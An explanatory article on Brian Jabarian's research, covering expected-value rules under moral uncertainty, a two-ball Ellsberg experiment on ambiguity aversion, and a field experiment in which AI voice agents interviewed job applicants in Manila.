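# Brian Jabarian's research on decisions under uncertainty and on AI in hiring

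## Jabarian's career and his theory of choice under moral uncertainty

Brian Jabarian is an economist and philosopher who studies how people decide when they are unsure of the facts, the odds, or what is right. His early work is mostly theory. Since moving to the University of Chicago in 2023, he has turned to experiments on AI, including one in which AI voice agents interviewed job applicants.

Jabarian has a BA in philosophy and an MA in economics from Aix-Marseille University (2013–2015) and a master's in philosophy of science from the London School of Economics (2017), according to Chicago Booth's profile, *Brian Jabarian*. He defended his doctoral thesis in economics in July 2023 under Jean-Marc Tallon, according to the Paris School of Economics' page *Brian Jabarian*, and his doctoral thesis in philosophy at Panthéon-Sorbonne University that September. He then joined Chicago's Booth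 School of Business as Howard and Nancy Marks Fellow and as a principal researcher at its center for decision research. On his website, he announced a tenure-track post at Carnegie Mellon University's Heinz College from September 2026.

Jabarian also has ties to research on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. On 7 February 2023 he gave a seminar at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, a center for that research. Oxford Talks' listing, *Mr Brian Jabarian*, gives his topic as the two-ball Ellsberg experiment, which is about unknown odds, not the far future. In the acknowledgements of his philosophy thesis, *Opérationnaliser l'incertitude morale* (2023), Jabarian mentions a visit to the institute and thanks the philosopher William MacAskill and the Forethought Foundation for intellectual and financial support. According to the EA Forum's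 entry *Forethought Foundation*, MacAskill founded the organization in 2018, and longtermism was one of its main research areas until it shut down in 2024.

Jabarian posted a series called EAecon on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with their time and money. In his comments there, he discussed a first event, a newsletter and an online community. The publication list of the Global Priorities Institute, which closed at the end of July 2025, includes nothing by him.

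None of this makes Jabarian a longtermist. He appears not to have argued for or against the view in writing, and no title in the list of works on his website is about it.

### Two things one can fail to know

Empirical uncertainty means not knowing the facts or the consequences of an option. Economists call it risk when the probabilities are known, as with a fair coin, and ambiguity when they are not, as with a draw from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Normative (or moral) uncertainty means not knowing which standard of value or moral theory is correct.

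Jabarian worked on the combination of the two with Franz Dietrich, a decision theorist at the Paris School of Economics who also co-supervised his philosophy thesis. In a summary of their paper *Decision under Normative Uncertainty*, they describe a public health body that is considering compulsory vaccination. It may not know whether the vaccine improves health. Even if it knew that and every other fact, it could still wonder whether better health justifies overriding the will of citizens who refuse the shot, and no further trial of the vaccine would settle that question.

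Dietrich and Jabarian argue that economists' usual tools don't allow them to treat the question of which theory is right as one more unknown fact, though economists would naturally do so. In Leonard Savage's classic model of choice, a "state of nature" determines how the world is, and the decision-maker's utilities determine how good each consequence is. If the state also includes the truth about value, it already fixes the utility of every consequence, which makes this a different formal model. Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) point out in *Decision under normative uncertainty* that this model's closest formal relative is the "original position" of John Harsanyi and John Rawls, in which people choose a society without knowing who they will be in it or, therefore, what they will value.

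### Expected value of what?

Dietrich and Jabarian's 2019 preprint, *Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, gives the fullest statement of the model. A valuation *v* is a candidate standard of evaluation, a function that gives every option a number. One valuation may be utilitarian and another egalitarian, or two may differ only in how heavily they discount the future. The decision-maker assigns each valuation a probability Pr(*v*) of being the correct one. An option *a* is a lottery that yields outcome *x* with probability *a*(*x*). A pair (*x*, *v*) specifies both the outcome and the correct valuation, and its probability is the product *a*(*x*)·Pr(*v*). The model therefore treats what will happen and what is right as independent.

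The best-known advice for someone in this position is to maximize expected value. Dietrich and Jabarian accept that advice for the sake of argument and show that it is incomplete, because one can take the expectation at different points in the calculation.

Suppose a safe policy saves 40 lives, while a gamble saves 100 or 0 with equal chance. The decision-maker gives probability one half to each of two moral theories. Both theories value a guaranteed outcome by the number of lives saved, but one values a gamble by its average result and the other by its worst result.

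With the same facts and credences, the order of calculation determines which option ranks higher. One calculation first applies each theory to the whole gamble. The averaging theory values the gamble at 50 and the worst-case theory values it at 0, so its expected value is 25. Both theories value the safe policy at 40, so the safe policy ranks higher. The other calculation first applies each theory to the individual outcomes. Both theories value the good outcome at 100 and the bad one at 0, so the average across theories and outcomes is 50, and the gamble ranks higher.

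The worst-case theory's caution affects the choice only when one evaluates the whole gamble. The safe policy is then better if that theory has a probability above one fifth. When one evaluates only certain outcomes, the gamble is worth 50 however much one believes in the theory.

Starting with the outcomes is what Dietrich and Jabarian call Ex-Post Expectationalism:

EV_post(*a*) = Σ *a*(*x*)·Pr(*v*)·*v*(*x*), summed over all pairs (*x*, *v*).

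Starting with the whole option is the usual rule in the literature, which they call Standard Expectationalism:

EV_stan(*a*) = Σ Pr(*v*)·*v*(*a*), summed over all valuations.

The usual rule is only half ex-ante, though. It leaves the facts open while each valuation does its work, but it takes the valuation itself as settled. A fully ex-ante rule leaves both open. One first writes down the option's "value prospect" *p*, the chance of ending up at each level of value once both kinds of uncertainty count. Then one applies every valuation to that prospect and averages:

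EV_ante(*a*) = Σ Pr(*v*)·*v*(*p*).

This again gives 25 in the lives example, because the two theories agree on what each outcome is worth and the prospect is an even chance of 100 or 0. The standard rule and the ex-ante rule can differ only when the theories disagree about what an outcome is worth.

In the preprint's example, a decision-maker gives probability one half to each of two risk-averse valuations. Under both, an even chance of 4 or 0 is worth only 1, less than its mean of 2. The first option is an ordinary gamble, with an even chance of an outcome worth 4 under both valuations or an outcome worth 0 under both. The second option has a certain outcome, worth 4 under one valuation and 0 under the other. A vaccine mandate with fully known effects could be an option of this second kind. Both options give the decision-maker an even chance of 4 or 0.

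| Rule | What each valuation evaluates | Lives gamble | Ordinary gamble | Vaccine mandate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | the option | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Ex-Post | the outcome | 50 | 2 | 2 |
| Ex-Ante | the prospect with facts and values both open | 25 | 1 | 1 |
| Reverse | the prospect with the facts settled and values open | 50 | 2 | 1 |

(The safe policy scores 40 under every rule.)

### The case against the usual rule

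The last two columns show the main argument of Dietrich and Jabarian's 2018 working paper, *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*. The decision-maker is certain that risk aversion is correct, since both candidate valuations are risk-averse. The standard expected-value rule lowers the value of the ordinary gamble from 2 to 1 because of its risk, yet it leaves the mandate at 2, although the chances of ending up with 4 or 0 are identical. The rule is therefore neutral toward moral risk whatever the decision-maker believes about risk, and in that sense it overrides those beliefs. Toward empirical risk, it takes on the attitudes of the valuations themselves, so many people were also wrong to think it neutral toward risk in general.

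Dietrich and Jabarian gave an explicitly conditional defense of the ex-ante rule, which they then called the impartial value theory. They preferred it because it applies the decision-maker's own beliefs about risk to both kinds of uncertainty.

This is a good argument against anyone who thinks all risk should be treated alike, whatever its source. It has less force against someone who thinks caution is right when lives are at stake but sees no reason to be cautious about being wrong in ethics. The ex-ante rule also requires each valuation to evaluate a prospect that includes the possibility that the valuation itself is mistaken, an oddity the preprint acknowledges as intended. By 2019 Jabarian and his co-author had stopped taking sides, and wrote that choosing between the versions might be as hard as settling the old dispute over whether equality matters before or after chance events are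 resolved. Jabarian did return to the question in a chapter of his philosophy thesis entitled "A Defense of Ex-Ante Expectationalism".

### When the choice of rule makes no difference

There are more than four rules, because one can settle any part of the facts or of the moral truth before applying the valuations, and each way of doing so (formally, each partition of the set of outcome–valuation pairs) defines its own rule. Dietrich and Jabarian prove that all these rules give the same values if and only if the decision-maker is certain that the correct valuation is of the von Neumann–Morgenstern type. Under such a valuation, the value of a gamble is the average value of its outcomes: *v*(*a*) = Σ *a*(*x*)·*v*(*x*).

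The "if" half holds because, when every valuation is an average, the whole calculation is an average of averages, and the order of averaging doesn't matter.

For the "only if" half, suppose the decision-maker gives some probability to a valuation *w* that is not of this type. A rule that differs from the standard one only by settling the outcome first where *w* is the correct valuation gives a result that differs by Pr(*w*) times the gap between *w*(*a*) and the average of *w*(*x*). For some option, that gap isn't zero. In the lives example, the worst-case theory values the gamble at 0 and its outcomes at 50 on average. Half of that gap is 25, which is the difference between the two answers.

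The condition is demanding because the theorem requires certainty that value has this averaging property, and assuming or believing it is not enough. Philosophers and economists have argued since Harsanyi and Amartya Sen about whether value must have the property, and many models assume it for convenience. Anyone with even slight doubt about it has to choose a rule.

### Can one average moral theories at all?

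Every one of these rules adds up numbers from rival moral theories, and critics object that such numbers have no common unit. For example, if a utilitarian valuation puts the vaccine mandate 4 points above doing nothing and a rights-based valuation puts it 1 point below, the mandate comes out 1.5 points ahead at even credence. Multiplying all the rights-based numbers by ten doesn't change what that theory recommends on its own, but it puts the mandate 3 points behind. If nothing fixes the scale, the "expected value" depends on an arbitrary choice of units.

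Dietrich and Jabarian assume that the numbers are comparable across moral theories. They call this assumption "strong and debatable" and leave its justification to others. The philosopher Tarsney (2017) proposes one way to justify it, which is to base the comparison on the content of the theories, including what they imply about the nature of morality. The rate for converting one theory's numbers into another's would then no longer be arbitrary.

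This looks promising where theories share a subject matter. The two theories in the lives example both count lives, so they have a common unit. It is much harder to see what shared content would set the rate between utilitarianism and the view that forcing a needle on a person is simply forbidden.

### From moral doubt to climate policy

Jabarian's philosophy thesis also asks whether people have this kind of doubt. He interviewed policymakers, ran focus groups with US citizens, philosophers and social scientists, and then surveyed a large representative US sample. Because philosophers disagree about what moral doubt is, he wrote four scales for it, including one for ambivalence and one for how difficult a judgment feels. Jabarian reports that respondents did show moral uncertainty, and that the amount depended on what they were judging. However, finding a question difficult is much weaker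 than holding probabilities over moral theories, which the model with Dietrich requires.

Jabarian's economics thesis, *The Economics Of Moral Uncertainty* (2023), has three chapters. One covers the two-ball experiment. Another, written with the economist Elia Sartori, reports an online experiment that showed 706 people the same facts in different visual designs and writing styles. Medium-length posts in the style of Facebook did the most to trigger critical thinking, mainly among people with a high "need for cognition" (roughly, a taste for effortful thought). Jabarian and Sartori also argue that a larger share of critical thinkers makes surveys and elections more efficient but might make them more biased.

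The remaining chapter, which grew out of work with the economist Marc Fleurbaey, applies moral disagreement to long-run climate policy. The right policy depends partly on how much extra weight the losses of poorer people should get, and people disagree about that. Jabarian's model is called NICERIU, for Nested Inequalities Climate-Economy with Risk, and Inequality Uncertainty. As its name indicates, it belongs to a family of climate-economy models that allow for uncertain parameters and for inequality within each region of the world. NICERIU adds uncertainty about inequality and a range of "worldviews" about welfare, which Jabarian calibrated on a representative sample of 500 Americans.

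He combines the worldviews using what economists call an equally distributed equivalent, the level of consumption that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. Suppose two people consume 100 and 25. Someone indifferent to inequality would put the equivalent at 62.5, the average. Someone who cares only about the worse-off person would put it at 25, and someone with a more moderate view might put it at 50. All three answers are in units of consumption, which partly provides the common scale that the critics say is missing. Jabarian combines these equivalents with a new axiom of "minimal comparability" between worldviews to build a measure of social welfare that he calls Worldview-Inclusive Welfare.

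When he gave the distinct worldviews symmetric weights, the best tax policy was close to the one that a particular worldview would recommend, but more conservative and different in some specifics. His summary doesn't specify the tax rate or the worldview. The result may be mildly reassuring for a government, since it suggests that taking moral disagreement into account need not lead to a wildly different policy. But it is a result for one set of weights, and the worldviews are those of 500 Americans, while most of the people whom climate policy affects live elsewhere or later.

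Jabarian also acknowledges a limitation of the method in a footnote to the philosophy thesis. Restricting how worldviews compare makes the rules simple enough for a public administration to use right away, but it allows only a rather small set of value judgments. He writes that allowing more of them is possible but quickly makes the rules too complex to apply.

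## Why people avoid unknown odds: the two-ball Ellsberg experiment

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 blue balls. The other also holds red and blue balls, but the player isn't told how many of each. The player names a color, draws one ball and wins a prize if the color matches. People generally prefer the known urn, whichever color they name. This is the Ellsberg paradox, and no single belief about the unknown urn explains this preference. Someone who avoids betting on red there seems to think that fewer than half the balls are red, but then more than half are blue, and a bet on blue should look attractive.

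Jabarian's two-ball experiment uses a bet where people can't defend this kind of ambiguity aversion by saying that the unknown urn might be a bad one.

### A bet that ambiguity can only improve

Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, changed the rules of the draw. (Simon Lazarus is an economist at Princeton.) The player draws a ball, puts it back, draws again from the same urn and wins $3 if the two balls have the same color. With the known urn, that happens half the time. For the unknown urn, let *p* be the share of red balls. The chance of two reds is *p*² and the chance of two blues is (1−*p*)², so the chance of winning is

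*p*² + (1−*p*)² = 1/2 + 2(*p*−1/2)².

The squared term can't be negative, so the chance is never below one half, and it equals one half only if the urn is evenly split. With 70 red balls in 100, the chance is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. It is the same with 30 red balls, so the player doesn't need to know which color is more common. Jabarian and Lazarus didn't tell participants how they set the number of red balls. They chose it at random between 0 and 100, which makes the average chance 67%.

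The researchers recruited 880 Americans, representative of the country in age and gender, through the online survey platform Prolific. Participants put a price on each bet rather than choosing directly between the urns. To do this, they went down a list of sure payments from $0 to $3, in steps of 10 cents, and marked the point at which they would rather take the money than play. At the end, the researchers picked three bets at random, picked one row from each list, and gave participants whatever they had preferred in that row. The average payout was $3.50, plus $2 for taking part.

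Some participants dropped out at a three-question quiz, which covered the instructions but did not test whether people could work out the odds of the two-ball bet. Others failed attention checks. Participants priced most bets twice, and the researchers excluded anyone whose two prices for the same bet were more than $1 apart. That left 708 people.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Average price |
|---|---|---|
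| One ball, known urn | 50% | $1.18 |
| Two balls, known urn | 50% | $1.10 |
| One ball, unknown urn | unknown | $1.06 |
| Two balls, unknown urn | at least 50% | $1.01 |

55% of participants preferred a one-ball bet on the known urn to a two-ball bet on the unknown urn, even though the two-ball bet was at least as good. When both bets use two balls, the share falls to 45%, and the average premium for the known urn falls from 17% to 8.5%. Both shares include everyone whose average price for the known urn was higher, even by a few cents, so they probably include some people who were just imprecise. The average premiums are too large to be explained by chance.

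### Why models of caution don't fit

Most economic models of ambiguity aversion describe people who fear bad odds. In the "maxmin" model of Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, a person considers a range of possible probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case. The worst case for the two-ball bet is an evenly split urn, which gives a 50% chance of winning. Someone who chooses this way could be indifferent between the urns but would never pay extra for the known one. A milder version of the model puts a weight α on the worst case and 1−α on the best. If any mix of balls is possible, α = 0.6 gives the bet a value of 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7, which is above one half.

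In the "smooth" model of Peter Klibanoff, Massimo Marinacci and Sujoy Mukerji, a person gives every possible mix *p* a weight μ(*p*). An increasing function φ then converts the chance of winning under each mix into a value. For a cautious person φ flattens out as the odds improve, so bad odds cost more than good odds gain. The value of the bet is

*V* = Σ μ(*p*)·φ(*p*² + (1−*p*)²).

Every φ term in this sum is at least φ(1/2), the value of the known urn, however cautious the person is. The same holds for anyone who averages over the possible mixes, as in Savage's model.

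All this assumes that people believe what the experimenters told them about the draws. Savage's model alone allows someone to believe that two balls from the unknown urn always come out in different colors. Jabarian and Lazarus therefore also assume in their proof that the two draws are independent once the urn's mix of colors is fixed. They conclude that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake and that economists may need new models.

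### Did people understand the bet?

To check whether participants avoided unknown odds because they thought a lopsided urn was bad for them, the researchers had 179 of them price two-ball bets on urns with 40–60, 60–100 or 95–100 red balls out of 100. The average prices were $0.99, $1.32 and $2.08, and 147 of the 179 put the three urns in the right order. Half of this group saw these bets before the main ones, which could have taught them that lopsided urns are good. Yet the group's premium for known odds was about 1 cent higher than everyone else's, a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance.

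Jabarian and Lazarus seem to overstate this result when they call it strong evidence against misunderstanding. The test is weak because only half the group saw the teaching bets first. Its margin of error includes a drop of about 11 cents among those people, out of a premium of 17. It is also much easier to see that an urn with 95 red balls is good for matching than to see that an urn of unknown content can't be worse than an even one. The same group valued the completely unknown urn at $0.97, about the same as the 40–60 urn, whose chance of winning is at most 52%.

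Another 192 participants priced bets on drawing three balls of the same color. With the known urn, the chance of winning $3 is one quarter, so the bet is worth 75 cents on average, but participants priced it at 98 cents. People who overpay this much for a bet with known odds are probably not working out the odds of the other bets very well.

In an earlier experiment, Christoph Kuzmics, Brian Rogers and Xiannong Zhang had people choose between a known 49% chance of winning and a one-ball bet on an unknown urn. Tossing a coin to pick the color gives the bet on the unknown urn a 50% chance of winning, yet about 48% of people chose the known 49%. Watching videos about the options made this mistake less common when people could commit to the coin toss, but more common when they couldn't. Jabarian and Lazarus reply that the videos may have shown people what the experimenters wanted to see. That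 could be right, and it would explain why the effect changed direction.

In an appendix, though, Jabarian and Lazarus outline a follow-up that could weaken their own interpretation. The player bets on drawing one red ball, either from the 50–50 urn or from an unknown urn with at least 50 red balls in 100. They expect people to prefer the unknown urn. If they are right, people accept ambiguity when they can see that it is harmless, and they avoid the unknown urn in the two-ball bet because its advantage is hard to see. Jabarian and Lazarus also suggest that most people may use probabilities only when a question nearly states them.

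### Complexity without ambiguity

The table above shows that ambiguity doesn't explain the whole 17-cent gap behind the headline result. Both bets on the known urn have the same known odds, yet people paid about 8.5 cents less for the two-ball bet than for the one-ball bet, which is half of that gap.

To test the role of complexity more directly, the researchers told 158 participants that a lottery would fill an urn, with every number of red balls from 0 to 100 equally likely. This is a compound lottery, because chance determines the mix of balls and then which ball is drawn. When the two stages are combined correctly, a one-ball bet on this urn has a 50% chance of winning. Participants priced that bet about 7 cents below a bet on the known urn, so many of them apparently didn't combine the stages, or disliked having to.

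The most telling comparison is between the two-ball version of this lottery bet and the plain 50% bet. The two-ball version has a 67% chance of winning, which anyone can calculate, yet participants priced it about 13 cents lower. They disliked the truly ambiguous two-ball bet only slightly more, and that difference could easily be due to chance. Aversion to ambiguity can't explain why people valued the 67% bet less, because its odds aren't ambiguous.

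People who disliked one of these bets also tended to dislike the others. After a correction for measurement error, the correlation between aversion to the ambiguous two-ball bet and aversion to the one-ball compound lottery is 0.95. Part of this correlation arises because the researchers measure both aversions against the price of the same one-ball bet. Jabarian and Lazarus point out that people disliked the ambiguous two-ball bet significantly more than the one-ball compound lottery, and they suggest that the two-ball bet combines ambiguity with complexity. They also argue that ambiguity matters even if it works by making a bet more complex. That argument is reasonable for predicting behavior, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that people avoid ambiguity for its own sake.

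### Suspicion, and a mistake about the urn

People might also suspect that somebody has rigged the urn. In the two-ball bet, the worst mix a cheat could choose for the bettor is an even one. To lower the bettor's chances further, the cheat would have to change the urn between the draws.

To test for this fear, the researchers had 179 participants price two mixed bets. One drew first from the unknown urn and then from the known one, and the other reversed the order. Each bet had exactly a one-half chance of winning. If someone could refill the unknown urn after seeing the first ball, they could lower that chance only for the bet that ended with the unknown urn. Participants priced the two bets less than 2 cents apart, so there is no sign that they feared this.

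Some people may mistakenly imagine two draws from one unknown urn as draws from two unknown urns, each with its own mix, and this explanation is harder to rule out. When 192 participants priced a bet that did use two such urns, they valued it on average less than 2 cents below the standard bet, a difference that could again be due to chance. In the 2022 version of *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, Jabarian and Lazarus accept that this mistake could explain the result. In the 2023 version, they argue that the mistake isn't enough to explain it, because two urns filled separately by the same random procedure still produce a match at least half the time.

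This is true for someone who averages over everything that could be in the urns. But someone who fears the worst will notice that one urn could be all red and the other all blue, so the balls would never match. That person would avoid the bet for the reason the maxmin model gives, and economists would need no new model to explain it. Jabarian and Lazarus propose a good test, which is to tell people that at least 95 of the 100 balls share a color without saying which. People who picture one urn should pay a lot for that bet, while those who picture two should think the odds are little better than a coin toss.

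### Unknown odds as a moral burden

The two-ball bet began as an objection to a theory in moral philosophy, Thomas Rowe and Alex Voorhoeve's "pluralist egalitarianism under uncertainty". Their 2018 paper, *Egalitarianism under severe uncertainty*, opens with the 2009 swine flu pandemic, when the UK government had to decide whether to spend £1.2 billion, about 1% of that year's health budget, on preparations that included enough antivirals and vaccine for everyone. Under the theory, a government should improve people's prospects, raise total well-being, and reduce inequality both in prospects and in how lives turn out. Rowe and Voorhoeve also count unknown odds as a burden on the people who face them.

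Suppose Ann will have a lifetime well-being of 50 if she goes blind and 80 if a drug cures her. A familiar drug works half the time, so its expected value is 65. Nobody knows how often a new drug works, so its expected value could be anywhere from 50 to 80. A cautious doctor who puts a weight of 0.6 on the worst case values it at 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 62. The doctor should therefore prefer the familiar drug, and would give up as much as 3 points of Ann's well-being to avoid the new one. If there is a second patient, Bea, the theory also implies that the two should share the uncertainty equally. It is better to give both women drugs whose chance of working is somewhere between 25% and 75% than to give Bea the familiar drug and Ann one with completely unknown odds.

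In *The Moral Burden of Ambiguity Aversion*, Jabarian (2020) objects to Rowe and Voorhoeve's aversion to uncertainty with a case in which Ann needs two doses of medicine. Each dose can be A, which works half the time, or B, whose odds nobody knows. He represents each dose as a draw from that medicine's urn and counts the treatment as a success if the two balls have the same color. Two doses of B are then at least as likely to cure Ann as two doses of A, but he argues that this aversion would lead the doctor to reject B.

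The medical story doesn't fit the urns very well. Matching colors would mean that Ann recovers if both doses work or if both fail. If she needs both doses to work, her chance of recovery is one quarter with A and *p*² with B. Since *p*² could be zero, caution about B makes sense again. Jabarian also gives Ann a well-being of 80 if two doses of B cure her but only 50 if two doses of A do, which favors B for reasons unrelated to ambiguity.

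Rowe and Voorhoeve also have a good answer even if we accept the urns as they stand. Their doctor can apply caution to the whole treatment instead of to each dose. If a cure is worth 80 and blindness 50 under either medicine, two doses of A are worth 65. Two doses of B give a chance of a cure between one half and one, so their expected value lies between 65 and 80. With a weight of 0.6 on the worst case, two doses of B are worth 71, so the cautious doctor chooses B. The case refutes the rule that one should always take the option with known odds, but the theory doesn't depend on that rule.

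Jabarian's argument is stronger when the doctor chooses one dose at a time. Before any draw, taking A and then B has exactly a one-half chance of a match, because the first ball is equally likely to be either color. Once the first ball is red, the chance of a match is *p*, which nobody knows. A cautious doctor who accepted the plan at the start may therefore abandon it after the first draw, although nothing has gone wrong. Committing to the plan in advance avoids the problem, but real doctors often can't do that, and sometimes they shouldn't want to.

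He also asks what right a planner has to be cautious on Ann's behalf if she would happily take the chance. Rowe and Voorhoeve could reply that a planner who doesn't know each person's attitude should adopt a moderate one, and that most people are either neutral or averse to unknown odds. The two-ball experiment weakens that reply, because if people also avoid unknown odds that can only help them, some of the aversion the planner would copy is a mistake.

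### From three-dollar bets to the distant future

The experiment shows what people pay for small bets online, so it can't settle how one ought to choose when nobody knows the probabilities of distant outcomes. A bias isn't justified just because it is common. Even if every participant had paid extra for the known urn, that urn would still have been the worse choice for anyone who wanted to win the $3.

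The two-ball experiment gives a reason to distrust the feeling that an option is worse simply because its odds are unknown. One can instead ask whether the option would be at least as good as the alternative under every probability consistent with the evidence. If it would be, as in the two-ball bet, the unknown odds are no reason to turn it down. Long-run choices will rarely pass that test. A government that moves money from a vaccine with a measured benefit to a project that might prevent a catastrophe in 200 years could achieve much more or nothing at all. Cautious and neutral decision theories differ on how much weight to give the possibility of achieving nothing. The two-ball bet doesn't settle that question, because its worst case is as good as the alternative.

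## AI voice agents as job interviewers: the field experiment

Jabarian has also studied the decision whether to hire someone after a short interview and a test, where much more is at stake than the $3 people played for in the two-ball experiment. He and Luca Henkel, an assistant professor of finance at Erasmus University Rotterdam, asked what happens when an AI voice agent conducts the interview instead of a human recruiter.

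An AI voice agent uses speech recognition to turn the applicant's words into text, a large language model (LLM) to compose a reply, and a synthetic voice to speak it. These steps have to happen quickly, because long pauses disrupt the conversation.

Jabarian and Henkel worked with PSG Global Solutions, a recruitment firm owned by the outsourcing company Teleperformance. They ran a natural field experiment, a randomized experiment in a real setting whose participants don't know they are being studied. The August 2025 version of *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) presented detailed results, including a 12% rise in job offers. In the September 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report the same rise, add a finding on the new workers' productivity, and explain the results by what they call "controlled variance".

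### From application to job

PSG recruits for customer service jobs that pay $280 to $435 a month, and people in Manila can find them through Facebook advertisements. They can apply online and interview by phone, or walk into a PSG office. PSG screens out few applicants at this stage. Between 7 March and 7 June 2025 it received 70,884 applications, of which 67,056 were eligible for the experiment. The experiment randomly assigned 40,103 of these to an interview with the AI agent, 13,557 to an interview with a human recruiter, and 13,396 to a group whose members could choose between the two.

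The interview follows a guide with up to 14 topics. It starts with practical questions, such as where the applicant lives and whether she can work changing shifts. It then covers career goals, experience and education, and ends with details of the job and the applicant's own questions. A full interview takes 10 to 20 minutes. Human recruiters and the AI agent use the same guide, and both can adapt their follow-up questions. The agent tells applicants at the start that it is an AI and that a human will make the hiring decision.

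Applicants who complete the interview take a half-hour test of their English and analytical skills. A recruiter then reviews the recording, the transcript and the test scores, and decides whether to make an offer. Not every offer leads to a job, because the client company may run further checks and many people never show up for training.

### One more hire per hundred applicants

The August 2025 version gives these rates:

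| Outcome | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | +12% |
| Started the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | +18% |
| Still employed after a month | 4.62% | 5.42% | +17% |

Each gap is about one percentage point, and chance is very unlikely to explain any of them. Jabarian and Henkel count everyone they randomly assigned, including people who never finished an interview, so the two groups they compare were alike at the start.

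In the last row, the AI group has more people still employed after a month because more of them had started work. Among those who started, 82% were still employed at that point in both groups.

In a November 2026 video for Chicago Booth Review's *AI Job Interviews Lead to Better Outcomes*, Jabarian says that the retention advantage lasts up to four months, and he takes it as a sign of a better match between worker and job. In the one-month figures, the better match appears only in who starts the job. He also says that in both groups, 40% of the people who left did so voluntarily. In the August 2025 version, about 59% left voluntarily and 41% involuntarily, so he may have swapped the two figures.

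After the experiment ended, 173 of PSG's recruiters predicted its results in a survey. Only 15% expected the AI group to get more offers, while 36% expected fewer and 49% expected no difference. Nearly half expected worse retention, and 61% expected worse interviews.

Applicants don't seem to have minded the AI much. They accepted 92% of offers after an AI interview and 94% after a human one, a gap that could be due to chance. In a survey, they rated the AI interview as less natural, but about as comfortable and no more stressful. After AI interviews, 3.30% reported that the recruiter had discriminated against them because of their gender, compared with 5.98% after human interviews. The difference is large, but only 14% of the people who received the survey completed it, and the figure for human interviews is based on 22 reports.

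In 5% of the AI agent's interviews, the applicant refused to keep talking to an AI, and in another 7% the system crashed. The AI group's lead in the table is more impressive because its results include these failures.

The agent reached applicants sooner, but recruiters then took longer to decide. Among people hired after phone interviews, the median time from first contact to offer was 6.7 days in the AI group and 2.6 days in the human group. The whole process took a median of 22 days in the AI group and 19 in the human group. eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* describes the delay as recruiters needing about twice as long to review the AI's interview notes, but the researchers measured days elapsed, so part of the delay may be applications waiting in a queue.

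Jabarian and Henkel estimate that a human interview costs $2.48 at Philippine wages and an AI interview costs $1.30 to $3.03, depending on the vendor. With a setup cost of $10,000, the cheapest agent pays for itself after about 8,500 interviews, and the most expensive one never does. The estimates don't appear to include any extra time recruiters spend listening to interviews they didn't conduct.

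### Controlled variance

Human recruiters who follow the same guide still conduct different interviews. One may skip topics at the end of a long day, and another may let the conversation drift. An applicant then looks better or worse partly because of who interviewed her and when. Jabarian and Henkel argue that the AI agent's main advantage is controlled variance, which means keeping the structure of the interview steady while adapting the questions to each applicant. They argue that this should matter most where many workers repeatedly collect the same kind of information.

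One possible reason less noise would lead to more offers, and not just better-chosen ones, is that most applicants aren't good enough. Suppose 20 out of 100 are, and a recruiter makes offers only to applicants with a better than 50% chance of being good enough. If the interview reveals nothing, everyone has a 20% chance and nobody gets an offer, but if it reveals exactly who is good enough, those 20 people do.

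The transcripts give this explanation some support. Half of the AI-led interviews covered at least ten topics, compared with a quarter of the human-led ones. The AI-led interviews also had more back-and-forth and fewer questions from applicants, both of which are associated with a higher chance of an offer in human-led interviews.

In the walk-in offices, where recruiters had to record a score from 1 to 3, AI-led interviews got fewer 1s, more 2s and about the same share of 3s. This fits less well with the idea that AI-led interviews give recruiters better information, which should make the good applicants stand out as well as the bad ones.

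Recruiters also relied less on the AI's interviews than on human ones, although they should rely more on interviews that give them more information. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 10-point higher chance of an offer after a human interview, but only a 7-point higher chance after an AI interview, when recruiters gave more weight to the language test. They may not trust interviews they didn't conduct, in which case they are not using some of the useful information the AI collects.

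Part of the result may reflect how often interviews ended early. Human recruiters ended about a quarter of their interviews early because the applicant didn't meet some requirement, such as living close enough, but only about 7% of the AI interviews ended that way. An interview that stops early covers few topics, so some of the AI's thoroughness comes from ending fewer interviews early. This may also account for some of the extra offers, since someone a human interviewer could in effect reject halfway through a call might reach the test after an AI interview and get a second look. Consistent with this, people who took the test after an AI interview had slightly lower language scores, 3.15 out of 6 against 3.24 after a human interview.

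### What changed besides the interviewer

Human recruiters graded their own interviews, while a recruiter who hadn't taken part in the conversation graded the AI's. The 12% therefore combines the effect of changing the interviewer with the effect of using a grader who wasn't there. Separating the two would require a group in which one human conducts the interview and another grades it.

This hardly matters to a company considering such a system, which would get both changes together, but it matters a lot for the claim that AI collects better information. If the gain comes from having someone other than the interviewer grade the interview, recruiters could get it without AI by grading each other's interviews.

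In the walk-in offices, which handled about a quarter of the applications, human recruiters met applicants face to face, while the AI agent spoke to them by phone.

Recruiters also knew which interviews the AI had conducted. Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone* says they didn't, but Jabarian and Henkel say they did. A recruiter who expected the AI to do badly might have made allowances for the applicants who had to talk to it. Jabarian and Henkel show that the result doesn't depend on a few enthusiasts. Of the 61 recruiters with at least 25 applications of each kind, 69% made offers at a higher rate in the AI group, but this doesn't rule out leniency shared by most recruiters.

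The best evidence against leniency comes from later outcomes, which should have been worse for the extra hires if recruiters had merely lowered their standards. Of those who accepted an offer, 73% in the AI group started the job, compared with 69% in the human group, and Jabarian and Henkel found no decline in the productivity of hired workers.

This is reassuring, but the comparison among hired workers isn't fully random, because the interviews affected who was hired. Weaker applicants might be more likely to start because they have fewer other offers. The extra hires could also be somewhat less productive without changing the average much. They make up about 15% of the people who started in the AI group, so if they were 10% less productive than everyone else, the group's average would fall by only 1.5%.

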